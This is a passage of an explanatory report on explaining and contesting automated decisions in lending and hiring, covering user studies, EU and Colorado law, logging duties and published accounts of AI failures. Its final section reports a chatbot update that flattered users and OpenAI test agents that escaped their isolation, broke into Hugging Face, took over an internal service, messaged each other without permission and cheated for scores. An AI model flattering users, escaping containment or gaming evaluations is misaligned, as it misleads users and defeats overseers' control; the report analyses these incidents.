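| How does the employer find and correct failures? | Tests and monitoring | Yes |

The employer could therefore meet the duty, under both Colorado law and Article 86 of the AI Act, to describe the tool's role. Article 86 also requires the employer to explain the "main elements of the decision", which is harder. If a recruiter reads every CV and makes the decision, the employer can give the recruiter's reasons. But if the recruiter reads only CVs that score 65 or more, nobody at the bank has a reason for rejecting this candidate, so the employer has to find out what affected the score.

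Repeated runs are the best way to do that. Suppose the vendor runs the candidate's CV 20 times and the score reaches 65 only twice. When the vendor fills the two-year gap with an ordinary job, the score reaches 65 in 17 of 20 runs. Adding another year of leadership to the original CV raises the number only from two to four, which could easily be chance. The explanation "limited leadership experience" was therefore misleading, and the candidate was right about the gap. Repeated runs also provide the kind of explanation that the GDPR ruling on credit profiles suggested.

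The vendor must use the same version of the model and the same instructions as in the original decision, or it will explain a different system. It also has to know which changes to test, since a CV can be changed in countless ways and some details may matter only in combination, like the applicant's income and savings. The model's own explanation is useful as a list of suggestions, provided that the vendor also tests things it leaves out, such as the employment gap, the candidate's name and any notes from recruiters.

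Another option is to give the language model less to decide. Young describes a method in which a model translates a question into a short computer program, and the program calculates the answer. The hiring vendor could similarly use the model only to extract facts from each CV, such as qualifications and years spent leading a team, and then calculate the score from a published points table. The score would leave out strengths that the table does not cover, and the model could still misread a CV. But the bank could send the candidate the extracted facts with her points. If the model had recorded no leadership experience, she could point to the line in her CV about the team of six.

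## Do explanations help people judge and contest decisions?

Sending the candidate the facts that the model took from her CV helps only if she reads them, notices what is missing and persuades someone at the bank to look again. An accurate explanation can fail at any of these steps, and the people who design explanation methods seldom check whether it does. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey which found that only about 20% of the methods it covered had been evaluated with users.

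The studies that do involve people measure different effects. An explanation can make people trust a system more, so they follow it more often. It can help them judge when to trust the system, so they follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. It can also improve outcomes by helping professionals make more correct decisions or helping affected people get wrong decisions reversed.

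A little arithmetic shows how these effects come apart. Suppose a loan officer gets a recommendation to approve or refuse each application. If the model is right in a share *a* of cases, and the officer follows a share *r* of its right recommendations and a share *w* of its wrong ones, the share of correct decisions is

$$A = a\,r + (1-a)(1-w)$$

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and an officer follows 70% of its recommendations, regardless of whether they are right. The officer then decides correctly in 62% of cases. If explanations lead the officer to follow 85% of the recommendations, still regardless of whether they are right, that figure rises to 71%, even though the officer is no better at spotting mistakes. With a model that is right only half the time, the same explanations would not change the officer's accuracy. Explanations make trust better placed only if they widen the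 gap between the share of right recommendations the officer follows and the share of wrong ones.

### Professionals who use AI advice

In 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some participants saw only the model's predictions, while others also saw its formula. People who saw a formula with two inputs were better at predicting the model's output, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. Those who saw a formula were worse at correcting the model's large mistakes, such as its price for an odd apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspect that the formula gave them too much to look at.

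This is some evidence against the claim that readable models let people find errors. But the doctors who questioned the asthma rule had medical training and time to study it, while these participants were members of the public pricing one apartment after another.

Gagan Bansal and colleagues ran a similar test the same year with about 1,600 people, who either judged whether product reviews were positive or answered questions from a US law school entrance test. The AI was about as accurate as the participants, and the two together could do better than either alone. Explanations did not increase that gain. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct, so both *r* and *w* rose.

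Explanations also did little to protect hospital staff from a bad model. In a 2023 trial, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 US clinicians whether patients with acute breathing failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. They then received advice from ordinary models for some patients and from deliberately biased models for others. One biased model gave everyone aged 80 or over a high risk of pneumonia. A randomly chosen group also saw explanations in the form of X-ray heat maps.

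| Advice from | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change in accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary models | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased models | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps for the biased models highlighted areas that had nothing to do with the diagnosis, which should have been a warning. Yet showing clinicians the heat maps recovered only about two of the lost points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two-thirds of the clinicians had not known that AI models could be biased in this way.

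Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Adding an explanation from the AI made no significant difference.

Some experiments had better results. Also in 2024, Julian Senoner and colleagues gave heat maps to factory workers checking electronic products for defects and to radiologists looking for lung lesions. The factory workers scored 7.7 percentage points higher than colleagues who got AI advice without an explanation, and the radiologists scored 4.7 points higher. These heat maps marked where the defect or lesion was supposed to be, so an expert could look there and see whether the AI was right. In Jabbour's trial, clinicians could not tell from a highlighted patch of lung whether the shadow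 there came from pneumonia or heart failure.

In a 2023 study by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with AI help. Explanations reduced their reliance on wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to check, such as a highlighted path. When checking took as much effort as solving the maze, people tended to accept the AI's answer.

But an explanation that improves decisions on average may still not protect people from the system's mistakes. In 2024, Drew Prinster and colleagues gave 220 physicians AI advice on chest X-rays, explained either by marking the relevant area or by showing similar images from past patients. When the AI was right, physicians reached the correct diagnosis in 92.8% of cases with the marked area and 85.3% with past images. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%. By the formula above, marking the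 area is the better choice if the AI is right more than a quarter of the time. However, with either explanation, physicians misdiagnosed about three quarters of the cases the AI got wrong.

More recent experiments mostly fit this pattern. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion and could then switch. When the suggestion was wrong and came with a written explanation, people without AI experience switched to it 73.3% of the time. People with AI experience did so only 36.9% of the time, but they switched 59.0% of the time when the explanation was a bar chart. With written explanations, the experienced group switched to correct suggestions only 51.1% of the time, so the gap between *r* and *w* was 14 points. Few refused applicants work with AI, so the results for inexperienced people are the most relevant to them.

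*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested 48 people on parole decisions. They agreed with the AI 58.9% of the time without explanations of its fairness and 56.6% with them. With so few participants, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about seven points to a rise of about two. Participants' confidence in their decisions did not change significantly either. The paper did find that the explanations made decisions fairer, so they may have changed which recommendations people accepted more than how many. The agreement rate cannot show this because it counts right and wrong recommendations together.

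In these experiments, people look at one recommendation at a time, but people increasingly hand over whole tasks to language models and AI agents. *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction*, a systematic review (Reinhard, Li and colleagues, 2026), calls for research on these systems. Someone who receives an agent's finished work with an explanation attached may have even less reason to check it.

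### Trust in an unfavourable court ruling

Explanations tend to raise trust. In a 2025 meta-analysis of 90 studies, Zahra Atf and Peter Lewis found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable a system is and how much people trust it. More trust can be enough to improve a professional's decisions when the model is good, but it can harm a person who is subject to a wrong decision.

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release of November 2026, gives these results on seven-point scales:

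| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, sees this as a sign that explanations help people feel that a process is fair. Feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. It is good for people to feel respected, and they save money and worry if they don't appeal a correct decision. But the results also suggest that the content of the explanation mattered little. An explanation of the recommendation itself lowered the intention to appeal by 0.93 points, and a general description of the AI lowered it by nearly as much, 0.80 points, even though a general description cannot reveal a mistake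 in somebody's case. In a much smaller experiment from 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues gave some users of a nutrition app explanations that contained no information, and these seemed to raise trust about as much as real ones.

Fewer appeals are a good thing if the rulings are right, but the Dublin figures do not separate right rulings from wrong ones. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people who lose in court, 100 lose wrongly. Without explanations, 60% of those who rightly lost and 60% of those who wrongly lost appeal. If explanations lower both rates to 45%, the courts avoid 135 hopeless appeals, but 15 more people who should have won do not appeal. A court that measured only trust or the number of appeals would count the whole drop of 150 appeals as a success.

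A better experiment would give half the participants a ruling with a mistake in it, such as a wrong date that the explanation mentions. A useful explanation should then make people less likely to appeal against the sound ruling and more likely to appeal against the faulty one. The Dublin participants only imagined losing, and people who have lost real money may read an explanation more suspiciously.

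### What lawyers made of three explanation methods

State and colleagues asked people who work on AI and law to judge explanations of the kind a bank might send. They trained a credit model on data from southern Germany and explained its decisions with SHAP, the counterfactual method DiCE, and LORE, which gives the rule behind a refusal and a rule that would have led to approval. The participants played the bank's in-house legal adviser and considered whether each explanation satisfied the GDPR. Nine completed a questionnaire, and the researchers interviewed six legal professionals.

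The experts found the explanations hard to understand and thought they lacked information. Their views on compliance were mixed, so State and colleagues could not say that any of the methods met the GDPR's requirements. The experts cared most about whether a customer could use the explanation to exercise their rights, including the right to contest the decision. Nine experts are too few to settle a legal question, but the customers who are meant to use these explanations would probably struggle with them more than the specialists did. The study also assumed that the bank was honest, which made it an easier test of the methods.

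Research does not seem to have solved this problem. Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber reviewed work on law and explainable AI in 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), their review found that the papers meant to bridge the two fields mostly fail to do so. One reason may be the gap Górski describes between a technical explanation and a legal justification.

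### Changing the next decision or this one

People want explanations for two purposes that are easy to mix up. *Recourse* means accepting the decision and changing one's circumstances to get a better one next time, as when an applicant saves until they reach 10. *Contestability* means showing that the decision was wrong. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues that researchers have worked hard on recourse and neglected contestability.

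They start from what the bank itself is trying to do. It approves an applicant if

$$\hat{p}(\tilde{x}) > \tau$$

where *x̃* is the data the bank has recorded, *p̂* is the model's estimate of the probability of repayment, and *τ* is the threshold that the estimate must exceed. By its own standards, the bank should use the applicant's true data *x* and the true probability *p*. If *p*(*x*) is above *τ* and *p̂*(*x̃*) is not, the refusal was a mistake and the applicant can hold the bank to its own policy.

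LIME and counterfactuals can reveal odd behavior in a model. For example, LIME might indicate that requesting a larger loan would make approval more likely, which contradicts common sense. The model must then be wrong about some applications similar to this one, but not necessarily about this one, so the bank could admit that its model treats loan size strangely and still be right to refuse the loan.

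Freiesleben and colleagues name three kinds of evidence that should make a bank reverse its refusal of a loan. The first is a data error that changes the outcome. The second is a decisive fact that the model ignores, such as a wealthy relative's binding guarantee to repay the loan. The third is evidence that other, equally well-supported models would have approved the applicant. The researchers argue that EU law already gives people some rights to such evidence. The third ground could be expensive for lenders, because equally good models often disagree about people close to the approval threshold, and a bank that approved all these applicants would in effect lower the threshold.

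In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) propose a lower standard, under which an explanation supports a challenge if it shows a serious enough possibility of error that the bank must review the decision. The strange result about loan size might meet this standard, even though it would not justify reversing the decision. The standard seems right for a first letter, since the bank, unlike the applicant, can inspect the model.

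A counterfactual that exposes discrimination can be enough on its own to demand a review, such as one showing that an employer would have interviewed the same candidate had they been white. But it usually concerns something the person can't change, whereas people seeking recourse need to know what they can change. Huang and Grote describe a man called Kenji who would have got a job if he had had one more year of experience, or if he had been white. If the employer tells him only the smallest change that would have got him the job, it will mention the experience. Kenji may then spend a year acquiring it without learning that he had grounds for a complaint.

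Providing every relevant counterfactual becomes impractical as the number of characteristics grows. A model might reject a woman who is not white and accept her only if both her race and her sex were different, so combinations of characteristics need testing too. Even if each characteristic has only one alternative value, there are three counterfactuals to check for two characteristics and 63 for six.

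### When the bank records savings of 14 as 4

Huang and Grote also argue that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find errors in data or computation. The loan model offers a simple test. A woman has an income of 60 and savings of 14, which meet both thresholds, but the bank has recorded her savings as 4 and refuses her. What she can discover depends on what the bank tells her:

| What the bank tells her | What she can discover |
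|---|---|
| Her savings were too low | Very little, because she does not know how much the bank requires |
| Compared with an approved applicant, savings had a SHAP value of −1 and income 0 | That savings decided the outcome, but not that the figure was wrong |
| It would have approved her if her savings had been 6 higher | Nothing useful; she will think she needs 20 |
| It would have approved her if her savings had been 10 | That something is wrong, because she has 14 |
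| The model used a savings figure of 4 | The error itself |
| She can enter her own figures and see the model's output | That the model approves an income of 60 and savings of 14 |

The two counterfactuals describe the same change, but only the one that gives the total lets the applicant spot the mistake. Huang and Grote's criticism is therefore slightly too strong for this model, though it holds better for a realistic one in which a high income can make up for low savings. The software might then report that an income of 75 would have been enough, and the applicant would have no reason to think about her savings. No counterfactual method can detect the error alone, because the software has only the recorded 4 and not the 14 that the applicant knows is correct.

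A wrong entry does not always change the result. If her income were 40, she could prove her savings were 14, but the bank would still refuse her because of her income. Under Freiesleben and colleagues' definition, she would have no ground for reversal. The correction would still help her plan, because she would know she needed only a higher income.

The last row of the table is close to a proposal by Huang and Grote, who would let people test their own counterfactuals on the model a limited number of times. Kenji could use it to see how the result changes when only his race is changed. The limit matters to the bank because someone could find both thresholds to the nearest thousand in about 14 attempts by repeatedly halving the range. Five attempts would be plenty for an applicant to check her own figures. The test must run her figures through the same software as the original application,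 or it will miss errors like the misread decimal point.

Letting people see their data has led to successful challenges. In a study that the US Federal Trade Commission reported to Congress in 2012, 1,001 consumers checked their credit reports, which lenders use to calculate credit scores. About a quarter found an error that might affect their score, and about four in five of those who disputed an error got their report changed. Corrections moved roughly one consumer in 20 into a better risk category, which can mean a cheaper loan. The consumers found the errors by comparing the records with their own lives, without an explanation of how the scoring model had weighed each entry. Researchers helped them read the reports, so people who receive only a letter would probably find fewer mistakes.

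## Do deployers get what they need from developers?

A bank can tell an applicant which savings figure its model used only if somebody recorded that figure. In the loan case so far, one vendor built both the model and the software around it, so the bank knew whom to ask. Many real systems have more companies behind them. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) notes that different companies often share the work of collecting data and then training, testing and deploying a model. The duty to explain usually falls on the last company in this chain, which often does not hold the evidence it needs, as Piernot points out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*

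### Four companies behind one refusal

Suppose the bank's vendor licensed the scoring model from a specialist developer instead of building it. The vendor is then a *software integrator*, which connects the model to the bank's systems. A separate data supplier collects applicants' savings balances from their other banks.

| Company | Records it holds |
|---|---|
| Data supplier | Where and when it obtained each balance, and any later corrections |
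| Model developer | The training data, the test results, the reasons for the thresholds of 50 and 10, and the history of changes to the model |
| Software integrator | Which version and settings ran on which day, and how the software converted each figure before the model read it |
| Bank | The application, the output, any decision by a loan officer to overrule it, and the letter |

The bank refuses an applicant with savings of 12, and its log shows that the model read 0. The data supplier may have sent a 0, or it may have sent nothing because the other bank's system was down, and the integrator's software may have filled the gap with a 0. The bank can correct this applicant's figure either way. But it has neither the supplier's records nor the integrator's, and until someone compares them, it cannot tell how many other people the same fault affected.

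Value chains that include a language model are longer. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) describes companies that use a model through a cloud service and have a contract with the cloud company, but perhaps none with the model's developer or data suppliers. If a hiring tool also looks up a candidate's former employer on a search engine, the search company may not know that it contributed to a hiring decision. Several models working together can also behave in ways that none of them does alone, so complete documentation of each model would still not describe how the tool behaves.

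### What the AI Act makes developers hand over

The AI Act divides the information among several recipients:

| Provision | Who supplies it | Who receives it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 11 and Annex IV | Developer of a high-risk system | Authorities and the bodies that assess the system | Design choices and the reasons for them, what the system optimises, where the training data came from, test results |
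| Article 13 | The same developer | Deployer | Instructions covering purpose, accuracy, known risks, human oversight, and how to interpret outputs and collect logs |
| Article 25(2) | Developer of an ordinary system | A company that turns it into a high-risk one | Technical documentation, known limits and failure modes, access for testing |
| Article 25(4) | Suppliers of models, tools and components | Developer of the high-risk system | Whatever the two agree in writing that the developer needs to comply |
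| Article 53 and Annex XII | Maker of a general-purpose model | Companies that build systems on it | Intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture, input and output formats, type and origin of training data |

The bank receives only the instructions. The technical documentation is much more detailed and would normally include the reasons for the savings threshold, but the developer writes it for the authorities.

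Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe any features that help explain an output, but only "where applicable". A developer could argue that the instructions meet this duty if they define "refuse" as a high risk of default and state how often the model is right. The bank would then have to explain the main elements of the decision to the applicant under Article 86 without knowing either threshold. A stricter reading is possible, because a deployer cannot interpret a refusal properly without some idea of what caused it. The text does not settle which reading is correct.

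The duties in Articles 11, 13 and 25 take effect with the other high-risk rules, in December 2027 for stand-alone systems. Article 53 has applied since August 2025, although makers of models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. The information model makers must supply is fairly general. Annex XII does not require them to report how well a model reads CVs, for example, or whether its scores change with a candidate's name, so the hiring vendor would have to test both. Makers of freely licensed open-source models need not supply the Annex XII information unless the model has systemic risk.

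Article 25(4) could fill some of these gaps, because it requires a written agreement on the information, technical access and other help that a supplier will provide. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* shows that the AI Omnibus added "AI model" to the list of things such an agreement covers. But the Act does not specify what the supplier has to share. Schnurr sees some benefit in this flexibility, but warns that suppliers unsure of their obligations may refuse to sell to developers of high-risk systems, including medical ones. Companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series in which that paper appeared, and suppliers like them would bear the cost of stricter rules. These agreements are between the integrator and its suppliers, so the bank is not a party to them.

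### Colorado's deployers depend on what they receive

From 1 January 2027, a Colorado act requires developers to give more of this information directly to deployers. Developers must describe a system's intended uses, known harmful uses, known limits, and the categories of data used to train it, as far as they know them. They must also provide instructions for monitoring the system and for human review, and anything else a deployer reasonably needs for its notices to consumers. A developer that withholds some of this must tell the deployer.

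The developer must also notify deployers, within a reasonable time, of updates likely to materially affect the system's outputs. It can do this through public release notes if it alerts each deployer to them. Minor bug fixes are exempt, but the developer initially decides which fixes are minor. The vendor whose update misread "12.400" would have considered its new number format too minor to report.

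The weak point is that the bank owes a refused applicant details of the system only "to the extent" that the developer supplied them. If the developer leaves out the version number, the applicant does not get it, and the bank has broken no rule. The attorney general could act against the developer but would first have to hear about the omission.

This exception is fair to a small employer that cannot make a large software company respond, but it also leaves deployers with little reason to press for an answer. The GDPR's right of access has no such exception, so a European bank has a reason to demand the information before it signs the contract.

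### Updates and missing logs

Suppose the bank's model requires an income of 50 and savings of 10 in March, and the developer changes these thresholds to 45 and 12 in May. An applicant with an income of 46 and savings of 11 applies in March, and the model refuses her because of her income. In June she asks why. The bank runs her application again, gets another refusal, and finds that an extra 1 in savings would reverse it. It therefore tells her that her savings were too low, although the reason in March was her income. Nobody at the bank notices the mistake, because the model refused her both times.

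The bank would have had warning if it had logged the model's version. According to Piernot, businesses often record an AI service's inputs and outputs but not the version, settings, thresholds or later processing that shaped the result. For a language model, the missing records can include the instructions it received and the documents it looked up. Companies that host models also update and replace them, and an unchanged model can give different results when the data or software around it changes.

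The laws only partly address this. The AI Act requires developers to keep a high-risk system's technical documentation for ten years, but developers and deployers have to keep its automatic logs for only six months unless another law requires longer. Banks must keep the logs as part of their records under financial law. An ordinary employer could delete a hiring tool's logs more than nine years before the developer may discard its documentation. Colorado requires both developers and deployers to keep records for three years. The developer's records must include version identifiers and lists of changes, while the deployer's "may include" them. Neither law expressly requires anyone to keep a working copy of the old model, which the bank would need to repeat the March decision.

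### Uses the developer did not plan for

A recruiter at the bank might skip the hiring tool, paste 400 CVs into a general chatbot and ask it to pick the best 20. Schnurr considers that using a general system this way in a high-risk field would likely change its intended purpose. Under Article 25, the bank would then count as the provider of a high-risk system and have to write the technical documentation for a model whose design and training data it has never seen.

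The chatbot's developer would normally have to provide documents, information about known failure modes and access for testing. But the amended article lifts that duty if the developer has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use might be enough. Colorado's law has a similar effect, because a developer must provide documentation only for systems it marketed, configured, sold or licensed for use in such decisions.

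There are good reasons for these limits. A developer cannot document every use a customer might invent, and Schnurr warns against turning the high-risk duties into general requirements for anyone who supplies a component. *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, from the software industry's trade body BSA, also calls for duties that match each company's role. The case for the exemption is weaker if a developer's terms forbid use for recruitment while its own usage data show that thousands of recruiters use the product. The developer is then better placed than the recruiters to block or document that use.

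### How complete published documentation is

Audits suggest large gaps in what developers publish. In 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 *model cards*, the descriptions that accompany models on Hugging Face. Most included some information about training, but the limitations and evaluation sections were each filled in on fewer than one in five cards. A deployer needs those two sections most, because they help it judge when to distrust an output.

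Large companies do not necessarily do better. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, rates the makers of large models on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. IBM's score suggests that commercial secrecy does not rule out a high score. The companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models after release.

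Both audits measure public documentation, but a paying customer may receive more under its contract. The audits better reflect what a vendor gets when it downloads a free model, because that vendor usually has only the model card.

### The UK committee on tracing harm

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights examined the same problem for the people affected by AI systems. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, which the committee published on 14 September 2026 after an inquiry of more than a year, lists the difficulty of identifying the cause of a harm among the problems that arise once a system is in use. The committee found that AI systems are so opaque that it is unclear why they produced a particular result, and that people often do not know that a system affected them. People who don't know that a bank used a model will not ask the bank for the logs that could help explain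 its decision.

The committee also objected to how the law divides responsibility. According to UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), UK laws that could cover AI apply mainly when an organisation uses a system, so the burden falls on users more than designers. Developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to deployers, who tend to have less power and money and are not best placed to find the risks. The committee thinks responsibility should lie with whoever is best able to prevent the harm.

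*UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) describes a proposed AI bill that would require every company in the chain to carry out *due diligence*, meaning checks for risks to human rights, in proportion to its role and the seriousness of the risk. Some high-risk systems would also need approval before anyone could supply or use them. Organisations would have to give a "full and comprehensible explanation" of what they use a system for. The loan applicant would then learn that a model screens applications, which is useful, but not why theirs was refused.

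The government had two months to respond but made no commitments by the deadline, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

### Contracts

Without new legislation, UK companies will mostly settle these questions among themselves. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers, published a non-binding statement on liability for harm from AI. The taskforce expects parties to allocate liability mainly through contracts, and negligence law to apply where there is no contract, according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law*.

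A contract can be far more precise than a statute. The bank's contract could require the integrator to keep specified records, answer questions about a refusal within five days, and put the same terms in its own contracts with the data supplier and the model developer, since the bank has no contract with either of them. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for agreements between developers of high-risk systems and their suppliers, which would save small companies the cost of drafting their own.

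But a contract reflects the bargaining power of the parties, as the committee complains. A large bank can insist on logs, while a school that buys a standard product has to accept the seller's terms. In Colorado, if a system leads to unlawful discrimination, a court divides the fault between developer and deployer, and neither can generally use a contract to make the other pay for its own share. Developers have a reason to write the required documentation, because a developer that has supplied it keeps that protection if the deployer used the system in a way the developer did not intend.

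### Logs, versions and stored explanations

A standard log would help the companies with little bargaining power, because every product would come with it. For each loan decision, the log would have to include the figures as the model received them, the source of each figure, the model's version and settings, the output, and any change a loan officer made. At about a kilobyte per application, the bank's 52,000 applications a year would take up 52 megabytes, less than a few minutes of video would. A language model's log would be larger because it has to include the CV, the instructions and any documents the model retrieved, but storage would still be cheap.

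Privacy is a more serious objection. Such a log is a detailed file on people's finances or careers, and the GDPR forbids companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it. A sensible retention period would at least cover the time in which someone can challenge the decision. Six months is short for a job candidate who learns only later that the employer used a model.

Version numbers alone would not have helped the applicant from March, because the bank would have known that the model had changed but not what the old version's output for her would have been. The developer could keep every old version working. This is easy when the model consists of two thresholds, but the bank cannot arrange it for a language model that another company hosts.

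It would be simpler for the bank to produce the explanation on the day of the decision and store it. In March its software would have recorded that an income of 50 would have led to approval, and no later update could change that record. Doing the same for the hiring tool would take more computation. Testing five changes to each CV, with 20 runs per change, would take 40,000 runs for 400 candidates, so the vendor might do it only for those who just missed the cut-off.

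### Disclosure to a regulator or court

Even if every company keeps perfect records, a model developer may protect its trade secrets by refusing to give its thresholds to an integrator that also sells a competitor's model. Article 25 protects trade secrets when a developer has to help a company that has made the developer's system high-risk. That protection does not mention the written agreements with suppliers, but Schnurr notes that these must not compromise trade secrets either.

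Disclosing information only to an authority or a court avoids most of this conflict. The EU's highest court has already required this for contested explanations under the GDPR. An authority can also demand records from all four companies and compare them, which the bank cannot do. The authority could find out whether the 0 came from the data supplier or the integrator's software without showing either company the other's files.

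The applicant would have to trust the authority's conclusion, and authorities have too few staff to investigate every refusal. They also cannot inspect records that have been deleted. If the integrator deletes its logs after six months, an authority that asks in December about a refusal in March will find only the bank's copy, which shows that the model read 0.

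## What published accounts of AI failures explain

A company whose AI system fails in public has strong reasons to explain itself, so the accounts that follow such failures show how much companies can explain when they try. This section compares four cases involving a driverless car, a chatbot and AI agents (language models that carry out tasks with software tools). It covers the questions an application-level account has to answer: how anyone noticed the problem, how they stopped it, what caused it and what the company changed. It also covers whether an outsider checked.

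### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres.

Cruise staff already knew about the dragging when they met regulators the next day, but they did not mention it because they planned to rely on a video of the collision instead. In some of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the whole video. Cruise's written report to the federal road safety regulator also left out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another agency, and on 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, partly for misrepresenting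 their safety. Cruise insisted it had shown the full video.

The technical explanation was much better. Exponent, an engineering firm hired by Cruise's lawyers, found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact and therefore pulled over, and that it had failed to recognise that the woman was under the car. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars to change this software. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, hired by Cruise, blamed the incomplete account on poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. In 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report and paid fines.

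Cruise estimated in its recall notice that without the repair, a similar collision could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the same arithmetic as for the bank's retests, Cruise would have needed about 30 million miles without such a collision to be 95% confident that the repaired cars had fewer than one such collision per 10 million miles. Its driverless cars had covered only about 5 million miles, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. When failures are this rare, a company can hardly show from experience on the road that a repair works. Cruise could replay the collision in a simulator only because it knew what had gone wrong.

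### Two explanations for a flattering chatbot

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted conversations in which the new version praised bad ideas, including a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI first changed the model's instructions, then began restoring the previous version on 28 April. The restoration took about a day.

OpenAI's first explanation, published on 29 April, was that it had relied too much on short-term feedback from users. This was too vague for anyone to tell which part of the training was at fault. On 2 May, OpenAI published a longer account. It had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. The new signal had probably weakened another signal that had limited flattery. Other changes in the same update may have contributed.

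The second account also explained why OpenAI had released the update. The automated tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test measured flattery, and OpenAI gave more weight to the test and trial results. It promised to add such a test and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions.

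OpenAI described its explanation of the cause as an early assessment. It could have retrained the update without the ratings and compared the two versions, but its post does not report such an experiment. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that flattering answers were 69% rarer among free users and 75% rarer among paying users than with the latest GPT-4o. Outsiders can test a released model for flattery, but they cannot check what a training signal did to a version that OpenAI has withdrawn.

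### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

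Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, contained it, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports. An alarm at OpenAI went off on 19 July because of the agents' activity inside OpenAI. The next day, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which recognised some of the credentials from its own investigation. OpenAI stopped the tests and made its role public on 21 July.

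OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with a longer technical report, shows that OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the agents. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission. According to OpenAI's technical report, a security tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the alert to the same kind of test but advised that nobody needed to stop the test. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded an internal service, staff found that the agents had taken control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, closed the routes it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day the agents were exchanging messages and using the internet again. The leaders of the response had not understood the significance of the messages.

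OpenAI names four patterns of behaviour that contributed: cheating to get a better score, persisting with tasks that looked impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting one another's goals. The evidence on seemingly impossible tasks is strong. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

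The explanation that traces the behavior to training is less certain. OpenAI found in old records that during one of the training runs behind the research model, agents had increasingly probed systems they were not supposed to touch. Some received rewards for it, which OpenAI thinks "may have contributed". In an experiment on its safeguards, OpenAI also found that adding the instructions and software that customers get could reduce the models' tendency to break into infrastructure during the test more than a hundredfold. This shows that the missing safeguards mattered, but not where the tendency came from.

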